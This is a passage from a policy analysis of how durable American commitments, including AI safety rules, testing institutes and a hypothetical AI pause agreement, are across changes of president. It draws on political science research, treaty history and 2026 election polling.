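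Later work has revised the trade result. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found that democracies were steadier than non-democracies in alliances, UN voting and economic sanctions when a leader with a different supporting coalition took over. In trade, both kinds of government were more likely to change course after such a change of leader.

The two findings may be compatible. McGillivray and Smith compared periods with and without a change of leader, and in a democracy many such changes leave the same party in power. Leeds and Mattes looked for changes in the groups that support the leader. If only those changes disturb trade, a comparison that also counts routine successions would make democracies look steadier than they are. Either way, the 2022 result supports the interests view for policies that directly make some industries richer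 and others poorer.

In *Book Talk*, a podcast interview about that research, Mattes (2023) argues that the foreign policies of democracies are more stable than people generally assume. American controls on chip exports are hard to classify because they serve a security purpose, as sanctions do, but also reduce chip makers' sales, as trade restrictions do. The research suggests that the controls will be more stable if governments treat them as sanctions than if they treat them as trade policy.

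### What happens to American executive orders

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) is one of the first systematic studies of how long executive orders last. Thrower studied orders from 1937 to 2013 using survival analysis, which estimates how the chance of an event such as revocation changes over time. Orders were more vulnerable when later presidents disagreed with the policy. Thrower also expected orders to be more vulnerable if the president who signed them had a friendly Congress, because that president had less need to compromise.

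On one day in 1986, Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House called the orders obsolete or inactive, so their removal is weak evidence of political disagreement. Thrower's main effects are weaker when the analysis excludes these revocations.

*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) repeated an earlier study and extended it to nearly 6,500 orders issued up to January 2021. Presidents never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial orders. A typical order had an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the successor came from the opposing party, and about 3 points higher if Congress was friendly to the president when the order was signed.

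Presidents leave most orders alone for many reasons, including agreement and lack of interest, so the selection problem applies to a 74% survival rate. Lowande and Poznansky look for a reason that would also restrain a successor who opposes the order. Some orders have consequences that are hard to undo, such as selling land, moving equipment or releasing secret documents. Presidents revoked 21% of these orders, compared with 30% of the others. After allowing for political conditions, the hard-to-undo orders were 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked in the next term.

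These estimates have limits. Lowande and Poznansky classified orders by what the text told officials to do, without checking whether they did it, and they used automatic text matching for 63% of the orders. Their data do not clearly show that a change of party matters less for orders that are hard to undo. A president can also ignore an order without formally revoking it.

Two of their cases show how completed actions can bind a successor when a promise would not. In 2015 Obama ordered police forces to return some military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. Within six months, all the affected agencies had removed it from their inventories, and the government scrapped most of it. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this made no practical difference to what the police received.

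Obama had faced the same difficulty. On his second day in office, he ordered the prison at Guantanamo Bay to close within a year. Deciding what to do with the roughly 240 detainees held there proved very hard, and the prison was still open when he left office eight years later.

Most modern orders lack this protection. Until the early 1950s, a majority of orders directly affected government property or staff, but since Reagan's presidency only about one in five has done so. Orders that tell agencies to write guidelines or companies to report test results are among the majority that are more fragile.

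Revocation may also have become more common since the data end. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's. On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order. Even if only half of those were executive orders, he would have revoked about a quarter of the 162 Biden had signed, more than twice the average for a whole term.

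### Treaties and the Paris climate agreement

Treaties and executive agreements are the closest American equivalents to an AI agreement with a rival. Nyarko (2019) concluded that treaties last longer than congressional-executive agreements, which contradicts Hathaway's argument that congressional-executive agreements would be more reliable commitments.

The comparison does not show that sending a given agreement to the Senate would make it last longer, because the two-thirds vote normally requires support from both parties, and agreements with that much support might have lasted in any form. A foreign government can still learn from the vote whether the policy has supporters in the party that may govern next, and it should worry when a president avoids the vote.

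Obama accepted the Paris climate agreement on his own authority because the Republican-controlled Senate would have rejected a treaty. To make this possible, negotiators kept binding emissions targets out of the text, at one point changing "shall" to "should" at American insistence. The agreement came into force in November 2016, four days before Trump won the presidency.

Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement and stop carrying it out at once. Under the agreement's terms, a country could not give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement came into force, and then had to wait another year. The United States therefore formally remained a member until 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the next election and more than three years after it had stopped carrying out the agreement.

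Biden began the process of rejoining the Paris Agreement on his first day in office, and the United States was a member again by 19 February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025. This time the only delay was the one-year notice period, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

A change of party has reversed American policy on the Paris agreement three times. This fits the view that no government can bind the next. It also fits the interests view, because the two parties rely on different regions, industries and voters. The reversals are hard to reconcile with the idea that voters or institutions protect a democracy's promises. The exit rules delayed the first withdrawal but did not keep the policy in place.

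The UN climate convention, the older treaty on which the Paris agreement rests, had a better record. The Senate approved it in 1992, and the United States stayed in it through six changes of party in the White House. In January 2026 Trump ordered the country to leave it as well. Senate approval did not prevent the withdrawal, though US membership had lasted more than three decades and the convention had required little of the country.

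### The Iran nuclear deal

The Iran deal required more of the other side. Before the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions in January 2016, Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. It did so even though 47 Republican senators had warned its leaders in an open letter in March 2015 that the next president could cancel an agreement that Congress had not approved.

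Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. Britain, France and Germany had all changed leaders by the end of 2021 but were still in the deal, so a change of leader alone cannot explain the American withdrawal. The deal divided the two main American parties far more than it divided European ones.

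The talks that followed are a problem for the theory of leader-specific punishment. Biden had not broken the deal and wanted to restore it, so under that theory Iran should have been ready to cooperate with him. Instead, Iran asked for a guarantee that a later president would not leave again, and Biden's officials replied that they could not bind one. The talks failed, partly for this reason. Iran was treating reversal as a risk of dealing with the United States, and Trump's departure had not removed that risk. In September 2025 the three European governments brought back UN sanctions, which ended most of what remained of the deal.

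### Turning the record into a yearly risk

The figures for executive orders can be converted into a yearly risk of reversal. If the risk is *r* in each of four years, an order survives the term with probability (1 − *r*)⁴. An 11% chance of revocation over the term gives (1 − *r*)⁴ = 0.89, so *r* is about 2.9%. Adding the 4.5 points for a president from the opposing party raises the chance over the term to 15.5% and the yearly risk to about 4.1%.

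The United States was a legal member of the Paris agreement for about 8.9 years and left twice. Dividing the number of exits by the years of membership, when an exit was possible, gives a rate of 0.22 exits a year. If exits came at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a given year would be 1 − e^(−0.22), or about 20%.

| Commitment | Record | Yearly reversal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Typical executive order | 11% chance of revocation in the next full term | 2.9% |
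| Executive order facing a president from the other party | About 15.5% in the next full term | 4.1% |
| Legal membership of the Paris agreement | Two exits in 8.9 years | 20% |
| Active American participation in the Paris agreement | Two halts in 4.5 years | 36% |

The first two risks are well below the 12% that the illustrative AI agreement could bear, and the last two are well above it. The Paris agreement is a better guide to an AI pause than the average executive order, although two exits are too few for a precise estimate and the agreement is famous partly because presidents keep reversing it. Most orders deal with matters that few voters notice, while a pause would affect some of the country's largest companies and its rivalry with China. If the two parties came to disagree about a pause as they do about climate policy, a rival would be sensible to plan for a risk closer to the Paris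 figures.

A steady yearly rate also doesn't show when withdrawals are most likely. The United States has left the Paris agreement twice, each time after a Republican president took office, and no Republican president has kept the country in it. When a supporter and an opponent of the agreement are competing in an election, the opponent's chance of winning gives a rival country a better estimate of the risk than any long-run average.

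### Promises about a technology that changes within months

The statistics come from areas where a few years usually make little difference to what a promise means. An alliance signed in 1950, for example, still had a clear purpose in 1960. But an AI rule can lose its purpose while it remains in force. Suppose a law requires tests for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and developers learn to reach the same capability with half as much computing power each year. After three years, a model with that capability needs only an eighth of the computing power, so the law no longer requires tests for it. A hostile successor could undermine such a law by leaving it unchanged, and studies of revocation would still count the law as having survived.

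The Paris agreement's one-year notice period for withdrawal matters little because climate change develops over decades. In an AI race, a year could cover much of the decisive period, so the same notice would be valuable to a rival. But if a government stops complying as soon as it announces its withdrawal, as the Trump administration did in 2017, the rival loses that benefit unless it can see what the government is doing.

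Lowande and Poznansky's distinction between reversible and irreversible actions may apply to AI commitments better than any of the rates do. A government can restore a rule on chip exports, but it cannot easily recover chips that its predecessor allowed companies to sell. Once a developer has published the files needed to run a model, no later government can make them secret again. A commitment to prevent such actions can therefore be permanently undone by a single government. If each of four successive governments independently had a 10% chance of permitting an irreversible release, the chance that at least one would do so is 34%.

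Restraint can also be irreversible, as it was with the scrapped police equipment. A government that destroyed advanced chips under an agreement would leave its successor with fewer of them, even if the successor opposed the deal. This would protect the agreement only until manufacturers replaced the chips, so the protection would last longer if the agreement also limited chip production.

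## Whether voters punish a leader for dropping a predecessor's promise

Trump has twice taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement, which a predecessor had joined. Election results cannot show whether voters punished him for withdrawing, because people vote on many issues at once. Political scientists have therefore used survey experiments, in which they tell randomly chosen groups slightly different stories about a president and compare the reactions.

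### When leaders break their own promises

Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs. Tomz told Americans about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out of the conflict from the start, and in another the president threatened to send troops and then did not. The outcome was the same, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. When asked why they disapproved, 72 percent mentioned the president's inconsistency. Disapproval rose more when the president had escalated further before backing down.

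A promise to slow AI development is a promise of restraint, so a later experiment is more relevant. In 2014, *Backing Out or Backing In?* by Levy, McKoy and colleagues used much the same story with 2,226 Americans, recruited online and split into six groups of about 370. Some groups read about a president who promised to stay out of the war and then joined it.

| What the president did | Approval, no reason given | Approval, citing new information |
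|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out, stayed out | 51% | – |
| Threatened to go in, stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened to go in, went in | 53% | – |
| Promised to stay out, went in | 41% | 51% |

Breaking a threat lowered the president's popularity by 22 points, while breaking a promise of restraint lowered it by 12. If the president cited new information and the agreement of military experts, breaking the promise of restraint lowered it by 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. A president who gave the same reasons for backing out of a threat was 14 points more popular than one who had never made the threat.

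A president who wanted to end an AI pause would usually have new information to cite, such as intelligence about a rival's progress or a warning from defence officials. The 12-point penalty is therefore probably too high an estimate for AI, though an experiment about a war is an imperfect guide. The sample was also unusually young and educated. Levy and colleagues suggest that many participants may have understood a promise to stay out to mean "at this time". If so, voters would punish a leader more for breaking a pledge that specifies when a pause may end than for breaking a general promise of caution.

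Voters also have opinions about the policy itself. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2014) used an experiment on trade agreements to separate those opinions from the wish for consistency. People who already had a view on trade policy reacted less when told that their leader had broken an agreement. How much voters punish a leader therefore depends heavily on people who have not made up their minds about the policy. If AI becomes a familiar political issue, more voters will notice a broken promise, but fewer may judge the leader for breaking it rather than for the policy itself.

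The legal form of a promise may matter too. *Comparative Causal Mediation and Relaxing the Assumption of No Mediator-Outcome Confounding* (2016) describes an experiment in which 1,602 Americans considered a decision to use chemical incapacitants. Some learned that the decision broke an earlier US government commitment, and others learned that it broke a legal commitment. Legal status increased the audience cost, partly because people thought breaking a legal commitment was more immoral.

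### When someone else made the promise

No published experiment appears to vary whether a leader made a promise or inherited it. Existing experiments support different guesses about how voters would react to a leader dropping an inherited promise, depending on why voters object to broken promises.

If voters dislike leaders who say one thing and do another, as most respondents who criticised the president in Tomz's study said they did, they have little reason to punish a successor who never made the promise. A successor may also escape punishment if voters mainly judge competence. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) summarises research finding that voters care more about perceived competence than the nation's reputation, and that earlier work overestimated audience costs. A president who drops a predecessor's promise can blame the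 predecessor for making it.

But Levy and colleagues found that competence had only a limited and uneven effect. Their respondents cared more about whether other countries would believe American threats and promises in future. Voters could have the same concern when a new president drops a predecessor's promise, since foreign governments may trust the United States less no matter which president breaks its word.

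The closest evidence about inherited responsibility comes from wars. *The Decider's Dilemma* (Croco 2011) counts leaders as culpable for a war if they were in office when it began, or if they took over during it and have a political connection to a culpable predecessor. In *Peace at What Price?*, Croco reports that culpable leaders are significantly more likely to be punished at home for failing to win. Voters seem to treat a successor from the same party as partly responsible, but not a successor from an opposing party.

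If voters treat promises the same way, they will punish successors from the same party, who are the least likely to need deterring. However, Croco studied real wars rather than experiments, and losing a war does far more visible harm than cancelling a safety test.

Party loyalty does not always protect a leader from audience costs. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports an experiment in which the leader was Trump, Obama or "the president". According to Good Authority, a political science website, 1,991 Americans took part in January 2017. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for making a threat and backing down. The experiment varied which leader backed down but did not test whether it mattered who had made the threat.

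Party loyalty may matter more when the parties already disagree about the agreement. Tufts University's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* reports that Democrats and Republicans held opposite views on leaving the treaty, which allowed observation flights over member countries. It predicted that a Democratic president would have a political incentive to extend New START, the last nuclear arms control treaty with Russia, and that a Republican would be expected to withdraw. Biden extended New START two weeks after taking office. A president in that position gains support by following the party's voters on whether to keep a promise, and consistency matters little.

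Withdrawal can also change what voters want. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* reports experiments in the United States and Argentina. People who read that their country was likely to leave the Paris agreement became less supportive of it, especially if they backed the leader who might withdraw. A successor may therefore weaken the public support that would have led voters to punish withdrawal.

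Foreign governments may not treat all of a country's promises alike either. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth propose in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* that a reputation attaches more to whoever has more influence over the decision. If so, a rival would learn mostly about one president from a promise made by executive order, and more about the country from one that needed Congress.

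### What the historical record can show

Critics of the theory doubt that audience costs matter much outside surveys. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, argue that leaders usually avoid clear threats because they want to keep their options open, and that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about consistency. Trachtenberg (2012), in *Audience Costs*, examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs had decided the outcomes.

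Defenders reply that historians should not expect to find many examples of this punishment. Tomz (2009) argues in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* that it rarely appears in the historical record because leaders try to avoid costly retreats.

This reply is weaker for inherited promises, because leaders cannot choose them as they choose their own. A successor who badly wants to drop a popular promise will sometimes have to choose between keeping it and risking punishment from voters. If voters punished successors as harshly as they punish leaders who break their own promises, historians should be able to find more cases of such punishment. Some cases would still be missing, because a successor can keep the popular promises and drop only those that few voters care about.

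The critics' point about vagueness also applies to AI. Voters would find it much harder to tell whether a government had kept a promise to develop AI "responsibly" than whether a president had sent troops.

### Trump's promise to revoke Biden's order

A successor may have promised voters to break the predecessor's promise. The 2024 Republican platform said Biden's AI order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) reported the revocation as a kept campaign promise. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) also described Trump as "fulfilling his promise to revoke" the order.

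The figures from Levy and colleagues can illustrate how campaigning against a predecessor's promise changes a new president's incentives. Suppose that breaking one's own promise lowers approval by 12 points, and that dropping a predecessor's promise lowers it by half as much. A new president who said nothing about the promise during the campaign loses 6 points by dropping it. One who campaigned against it also loses 6 points by dropping it but would lose 12 by keeping it, so audience costs favour dropping it by a margin of 6 points.

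Even if voters punished leaders equally for breaking a predecessor's promise and for breaking their own, the two penalties would cancel out for a successor who had campaigned on dropping the inherited promise. Audience costs protect an inherited promise only if the successor did not campaign on dropping it, or if voters care more about the old promise than the new one. A rival government can therefore learn something about whether a promise will be protected from the candidates' platforms, months before an election. Supporters of a pledge also have good reason to ask candidates of both parties to endorse it, because the winner would then have to break his or her own word to drop it.

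Few Americans would probably have punished Trump for leaving Biden's order in place. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Broadly Favorable to Participating in International Agreements*, a poll from about the time Biden signed the order, found that only 14 percent named AI as their top concern among possible threats to humanity. In the same poll, 70 percent of Americans, including 67 percent of Republicans, wanted the United States to take part in a treaty limiting the development of AI and its military uses.

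Some of Trump's backers cared more. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others had heavily criticised the order's requirement that companies share safety-test results. Audience costs may help explain why Trump kept his promise, but his supporters' interests better explain why he made it. Keeping it also caused little disruption, because agencies had already finished most of the work the order required, though the duty on companies was still in effect.

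### The 2026 midterms

By November 2026 far more Americans were paying attention to AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in an NBC exit poll 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, gives similar figures for Texas (57 percent), Ohio (55 percent) and Mississippi (53 percent).

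AI appears far less important to voters in other polls. The Cato Institute also cites an October poll in which less than 1 percent of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote, and a Gallup poll in which they came tenth out of 11 issues. The questions differed between polls, and a voter who calls five issues major factors can still name only one as the most important. Together, the results suggest that many voters considered AI but very few voted on it alone. A president deciding whether to drop a promise would worry most about voters who might change sides because of it, and none of these polls measured how many such voters there are.

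Voters also decided some local questions about data centres, the large buildings that house the computers for AI. More than 30 restrictions passed nationwide in the election, according to a Semafor figure reported by International Business Times. The Cato Institute puts the number in Ohio alone at 21, so at least ten passed elsewhere. The measures ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval. They are a poor sample of national opinion because they came from places where opposition was already strong enough to get a question on the ballot.

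Campaign spending is also hard to interpret. Leading the Future, a political group that supports the AI industry, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stricter AI rules and received at least $20 million from the AI company Anthropic. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the two groups fought each other in several primaries but largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections.

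Public First and Leading the Future could both claim some successes. Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman, survived a primary challenge with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First group. Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat in Florida, won his seat after Leading the Future spent over $300,000 on him in the primaries. Alex Bores, a New York politician and critic of the industry, lost his primary after heavy spending by technology donors.

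The industry's clearest defeat came in South Carolina. Building the Future, a group closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. But Democrats also won in other places that had seemed out of reach, and voters were unhappy about the cost of living, so Graham might have lost without any argument about AI. The defeat still suggests that industry money could not protect a candidate in a bad year.

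### Data centres and safety pledges

Most of the anger in 2026 was about data centres. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general-election advertisements about them, almost all negative. Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor of Texas, wanted a moratorium on new data centres, an end to the industry's tax breaks, and a rule making developers pay their full electricity costs, none of which requires a government to test AI models.

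In the three states for which the Cato Institute gives figures, between 55 and 58 percent of voters agreed that AI would hurt society. Manny Rutinel, elected to Congress from Colorado, had made support for state AI laws central to his campaign. But voters who believe AI will do harm do not necessarily want a president to keep a particular safety promise. The published exit-poll figures do not cover promises, or show whether anyone voted against Republicans because Trump had cancelled the requirement to report safety tests.

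Brad Carson, a leader of Public First, told Miller and colleagues that the appeal of AI safety would be a litmus test for 2028. He has an interest in candidates believing this. In South Carolina, Andrews campaigned for phone-free schools and more protection for children online, which also have little to do with testing the most advanced models.

Voters matter more when a commitment restricts construction. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion of American data centre capacity. If the United States agreed with China to limit the construction of very large data centres, a president who abandoned the limit would face local groups that already oppose such projects, while a president who stopped testing AI models would not. However, local opponents might be satisfied if companies built the data centres elsewhere.

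### An experiment that could settle the question

A survey experiment could test whether voters punish a successor for dropping an inherited AI promise. Everyone in it would read that the United States had started training AI systems above a certain size. One group would hear nothing about a promise. The others would learn that the country had publicly promised not to do this, and that the promise came from

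- the current president,
- an earlier president of the same party, or
- an earlier president of the other party.

Half of the people who read about an inherited promise would also learn that the current president had campaigned on dropping it. There would be six groups in all. Because the policy is the same in every group, differences in approval would show how much people objected to the broken promise and whether they cared who had made it.

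If leaders lose 12 points for breaking their own promise and 6 for dropping an inherited one, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That is three times as many per group as Levy and colleagues had, and about 6,600 people in total.

If approval fell as much for breaking an inherited promise as for breaking the president's own, the claim that accountable governments keep their word across elections would be stronger. If it fell only when the two presidents came from the same party, a rival country would have little reason to rely on voters after a change of party. If it did not fall for any inherited promise, voters would not protect a promise beyond the term of the president who made it. Researchers should ask people for their views on AI rules before telling them the story,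 since Chaudoin's results suggest that those with firm opinions will react less. They should also ask people how they would vote, not only whether they approve.

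## Which American AI policies survived a change of president

The presidency changed parties in January 2021 and again in January 2025. Biden kept most of the AI policy he inherited from Trump. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order when he returned to office, but he kept more of the work done under it than the revocation suggested.

The table lists the main federal instruments from 2019 to December 2026. The last two date from Trump's second term, so they have not yet been through a change of president.

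| Instrument | Legal form | Content | Fate in form | Fate in substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's first AI order, February 2019 | Executive order | Research, technical standards, light regulation | Biden left it in force | Largely continued |
| Trump's order on government AI, December 2020 | Executive order | Principles for agencies, lists of their AI uses | Biden left it in force | Agencies still keep the lists |
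| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Statute | Research, coordination between agencies, standards | In force | Continued, with new priorities |
| Company pledges, July 2023 to July 2024 | No legal force | Safety testing, security, sharing of information | Neither president cancelled them | Left to each company |
| Biden's Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Executive order | Reporting by developers, tasks for agencies | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Reporting ended, much agency work stayed |
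| AI Safety Institute, late 2023 | Office in the Commerce Department | Testing of advanced models | Open under its third name | Testing continued, publication stopped |
| Budget office memos, March and October 2024 | Instructions to agencies | Rules for using and buying AI | New memos replaced them in April 2025 | Many checks stayed, the aim changed |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Presidential memorandum | Military and intelligence use of AI, classified testing | Under review from January 2025 | Classified cyber testing returned in a 2026 order |
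| Biden's data centre order, January 2025 | Executive order | Federal land for AI data centres | Trump revoked it in July 2025 | Land still on offer, on different terms |
| Biden's cybersecurity order, January 2025 | Executive order | Includes research on AI for cyber defence | Trump amended it in June 2025 | Continued in part |
| Trump's Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Executive order | Voluntary review of advanced models | In force | Not yet tested |
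| White House accord, September 2026 | No legal force | Internal controls and outside audits at AI companies | Standing | Not yet tested |

Trump's first-term orders required little of private companies. According to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, they directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to lead work on technical standards, and the budget office to look for ways to reduce barriers to AI. The 2020 order also required agencies to list the ways they use AI, and Congress put that requirement into law in 2022. The lists were still in use in November 2026, when Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) named them among the subjects congressional committees were likely to investigate.

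### What the 2023 order required, and what was left of it

Executive Order 14110 gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks. Most were finite tasks with deadlines, such as writing guidelines, appointing a chief AI officer in each agency or starting a pilot scheme to give researchers access to computing power.

A smaller part of the order put continuing duties on companies, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which a president can demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about its plans, its protections against theft of the model and the model's safety test results. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order gave officials no power to stop the release of a model that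 did badly in its safety tests.

By July 2024, according to the White House (2024), agencies had reported finishing every task due within 270 days. Only a few 2025 deadlines remained when Biden left office. For this reason, the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* concluded that the repeal had "little substantive impact". That conclusion is fair for the guidelines and appointments, which outlasted the order, but it overlooks the reporting duty, which would have applied to every new model above the threshold for as long as the order stood.

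The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required these reports every quarter, but it had not adopted the rule when Trump took office. If it had adopted it, his signature alone would not have removed the requirement.

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or change anything that hindered American AI dominance. It also gave the budget office 60 days to revise its memos on agencies' use of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations saw three possibilities for the new government: keep the measures that supported American leadership and cut the burdensome ones, repeal everything and start again, or repeal everything and replace it with nothing. The first came closest to what happened. The chief AI officers stayed, and Trump's AI Action Plan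 of July 2025 recommended building on the computing scheme for researchers.

The main element of Biden's data centre order, an offer of federal land to data centre builders, continued after the order was revoked. Biden signed the order in his last week in office. Trump did not include it in his first-day revocations, but revoked it six months later. His replacement also offered federal land, without Biden's clean-energy conditions. A study that only counted revocations would count the policy as ended.

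### A testing institute with three names

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023 to test advanced models and work with the companies that build them. No law created it, and Executive Order 14179 did not mention it. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The institute was renamed a second time after an order of 29 September 2026, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) explains that the order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their documents, except where the words come from a statute. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, report that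 the State Department extended the change to emails, speeches and job titles but also kept existing legal language. The order did not change the National AI Initiative Act, which will refer to artificial intelligence until Congress amends it.

The institute continued testing AI models after its first change of name. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces the institute's voluntary agreements with developers to the Biden administration. These agreements allow it to examine models before release for risks involving cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. By July 2026 the institute was working with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*.

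The institute is in much worse condition than this list of partners suggests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has since filled in. The institute also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

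Two former officials told the Associated Press the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear officials could alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Outsiders cannot judge which is happening while the reports remain unpublished.

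The AI Safety Institute Consortium, a related body, has a similar history. It began in 2024 with about 200 member organisations, which were to advise on how to measure AI safety. In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and gave it the goals of innovation and adoption, though The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) reports that it will "continue some of its previous work". Its six new task groups include one on risks and impacts and another on chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so it is hard to say how much the change matters.

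### Whether the June 2026 order restored what Trump had ended

By the spring of 2026, AI models could find and exploit software weaknesses on a large scale. The administration prepared an order in response, but Trump called off the signing after technology executives had gathered at the White House for it, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the version planned for 21 May was broader than the one Trump later signed, and that he reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry figures.

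Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June. The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives officials 60 days to set up a review in three steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model".
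2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

Every step requires the developer's consent. The order states that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

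There were two arrangements before the June order, and Trump had ended only one of them. PPC Land, a trade news site, was therefore misleading when it called the order a "full circle" return to the safety review that he had abolished 17 months earlier.

| | Reporting duty under Biden's order | Agreements with the testing institute | Review under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory for developers? | Yes | No | No |
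| Which models? | Those above a threshold of computing power | Those that developers submit | Those that do well enough on a classified cyber test |
| Which risks? | Several, including cyber and biological | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber |
| What does the government get? | Reports, including test results | Access to models before release | Access to models for up to 30 days |
| Status in late 2026 | Ended in January 2025 | Continuing | In force |

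The revocation ended compulsory reporting, and the June order did not bring it back, but voluntary testing had never stopped. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that five companies had submitted models to the Commerce Department's institute before the June order, although the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as the administration's "first direct engagement" with testing advanced models before release.

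The order adds to those agreements by involving the NSA, which can use classified knowledge of real attacks, although Biden's national security memorandum had already told the NSA to develop classified cyber tests. The order also selects models by what they can do, whereas Biden's threshold of computing power would have missed a dangerous model trained with less. But a developer that refuses to take part faces no penalty. According to King & Spalding, Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

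The order could still matter to a later president. Ropes & Gray note that, although voluntary, it creates new procedures, including the NSA's test and a period for government review. A successor who wanted compulsory testing could build on the NSA's test. A successor who opposed the order could revoke it or stop running the test.

### Old procedures with new purposes

The Chief AI Officers Council, which Biden's administration created to coordinate agencies' use of AI, still exists. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) compares the council's work under Biden and Trump. Under Biden, agencies were to adopt AI through a structure of reviews, lists and minimum safeguards. Under Trump, the safeguards remain but are meant to support faster adoption, and agencies judge their AI officers mainly by whether they get systems running.

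Denford and colleagues also found that the council's membership changed: 89% of the Trump-era members came from jobs in government, compared with 19% of the Biden-era members. These figures are weak evidence because they cover only 17 people under Biden and nine under Trump, and because the study classified the Biden-era members by their previous jobs and the Trump-era members by their current ones. The difference in official instructions is better evidence that the council's purpose changed.

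A successor may even be able to use an inherited safeguard to commit the abuses it was meant to prevent. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models a government that uses AI to make administrative decisions, such as who qualifies for a benefit. Because an AI system's answers are uncertain, officials need fixed tests and records to decide which answers they can act on. These create a line, which Peterson calls the "alignment surface", between actions that pass and actions that raise an alarm. A clear and stable line helps auditors spot violations, but it also lets a successor who wants to abuse the system learn by trial and error which abuses will pass.

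In the model, *x* is the share of government business that goes through the AI review, and *s* is how standardised the review is, both here between 0 and 1. An autocratic successor finds a harmful action that passes review with probability

1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + η*xs*.

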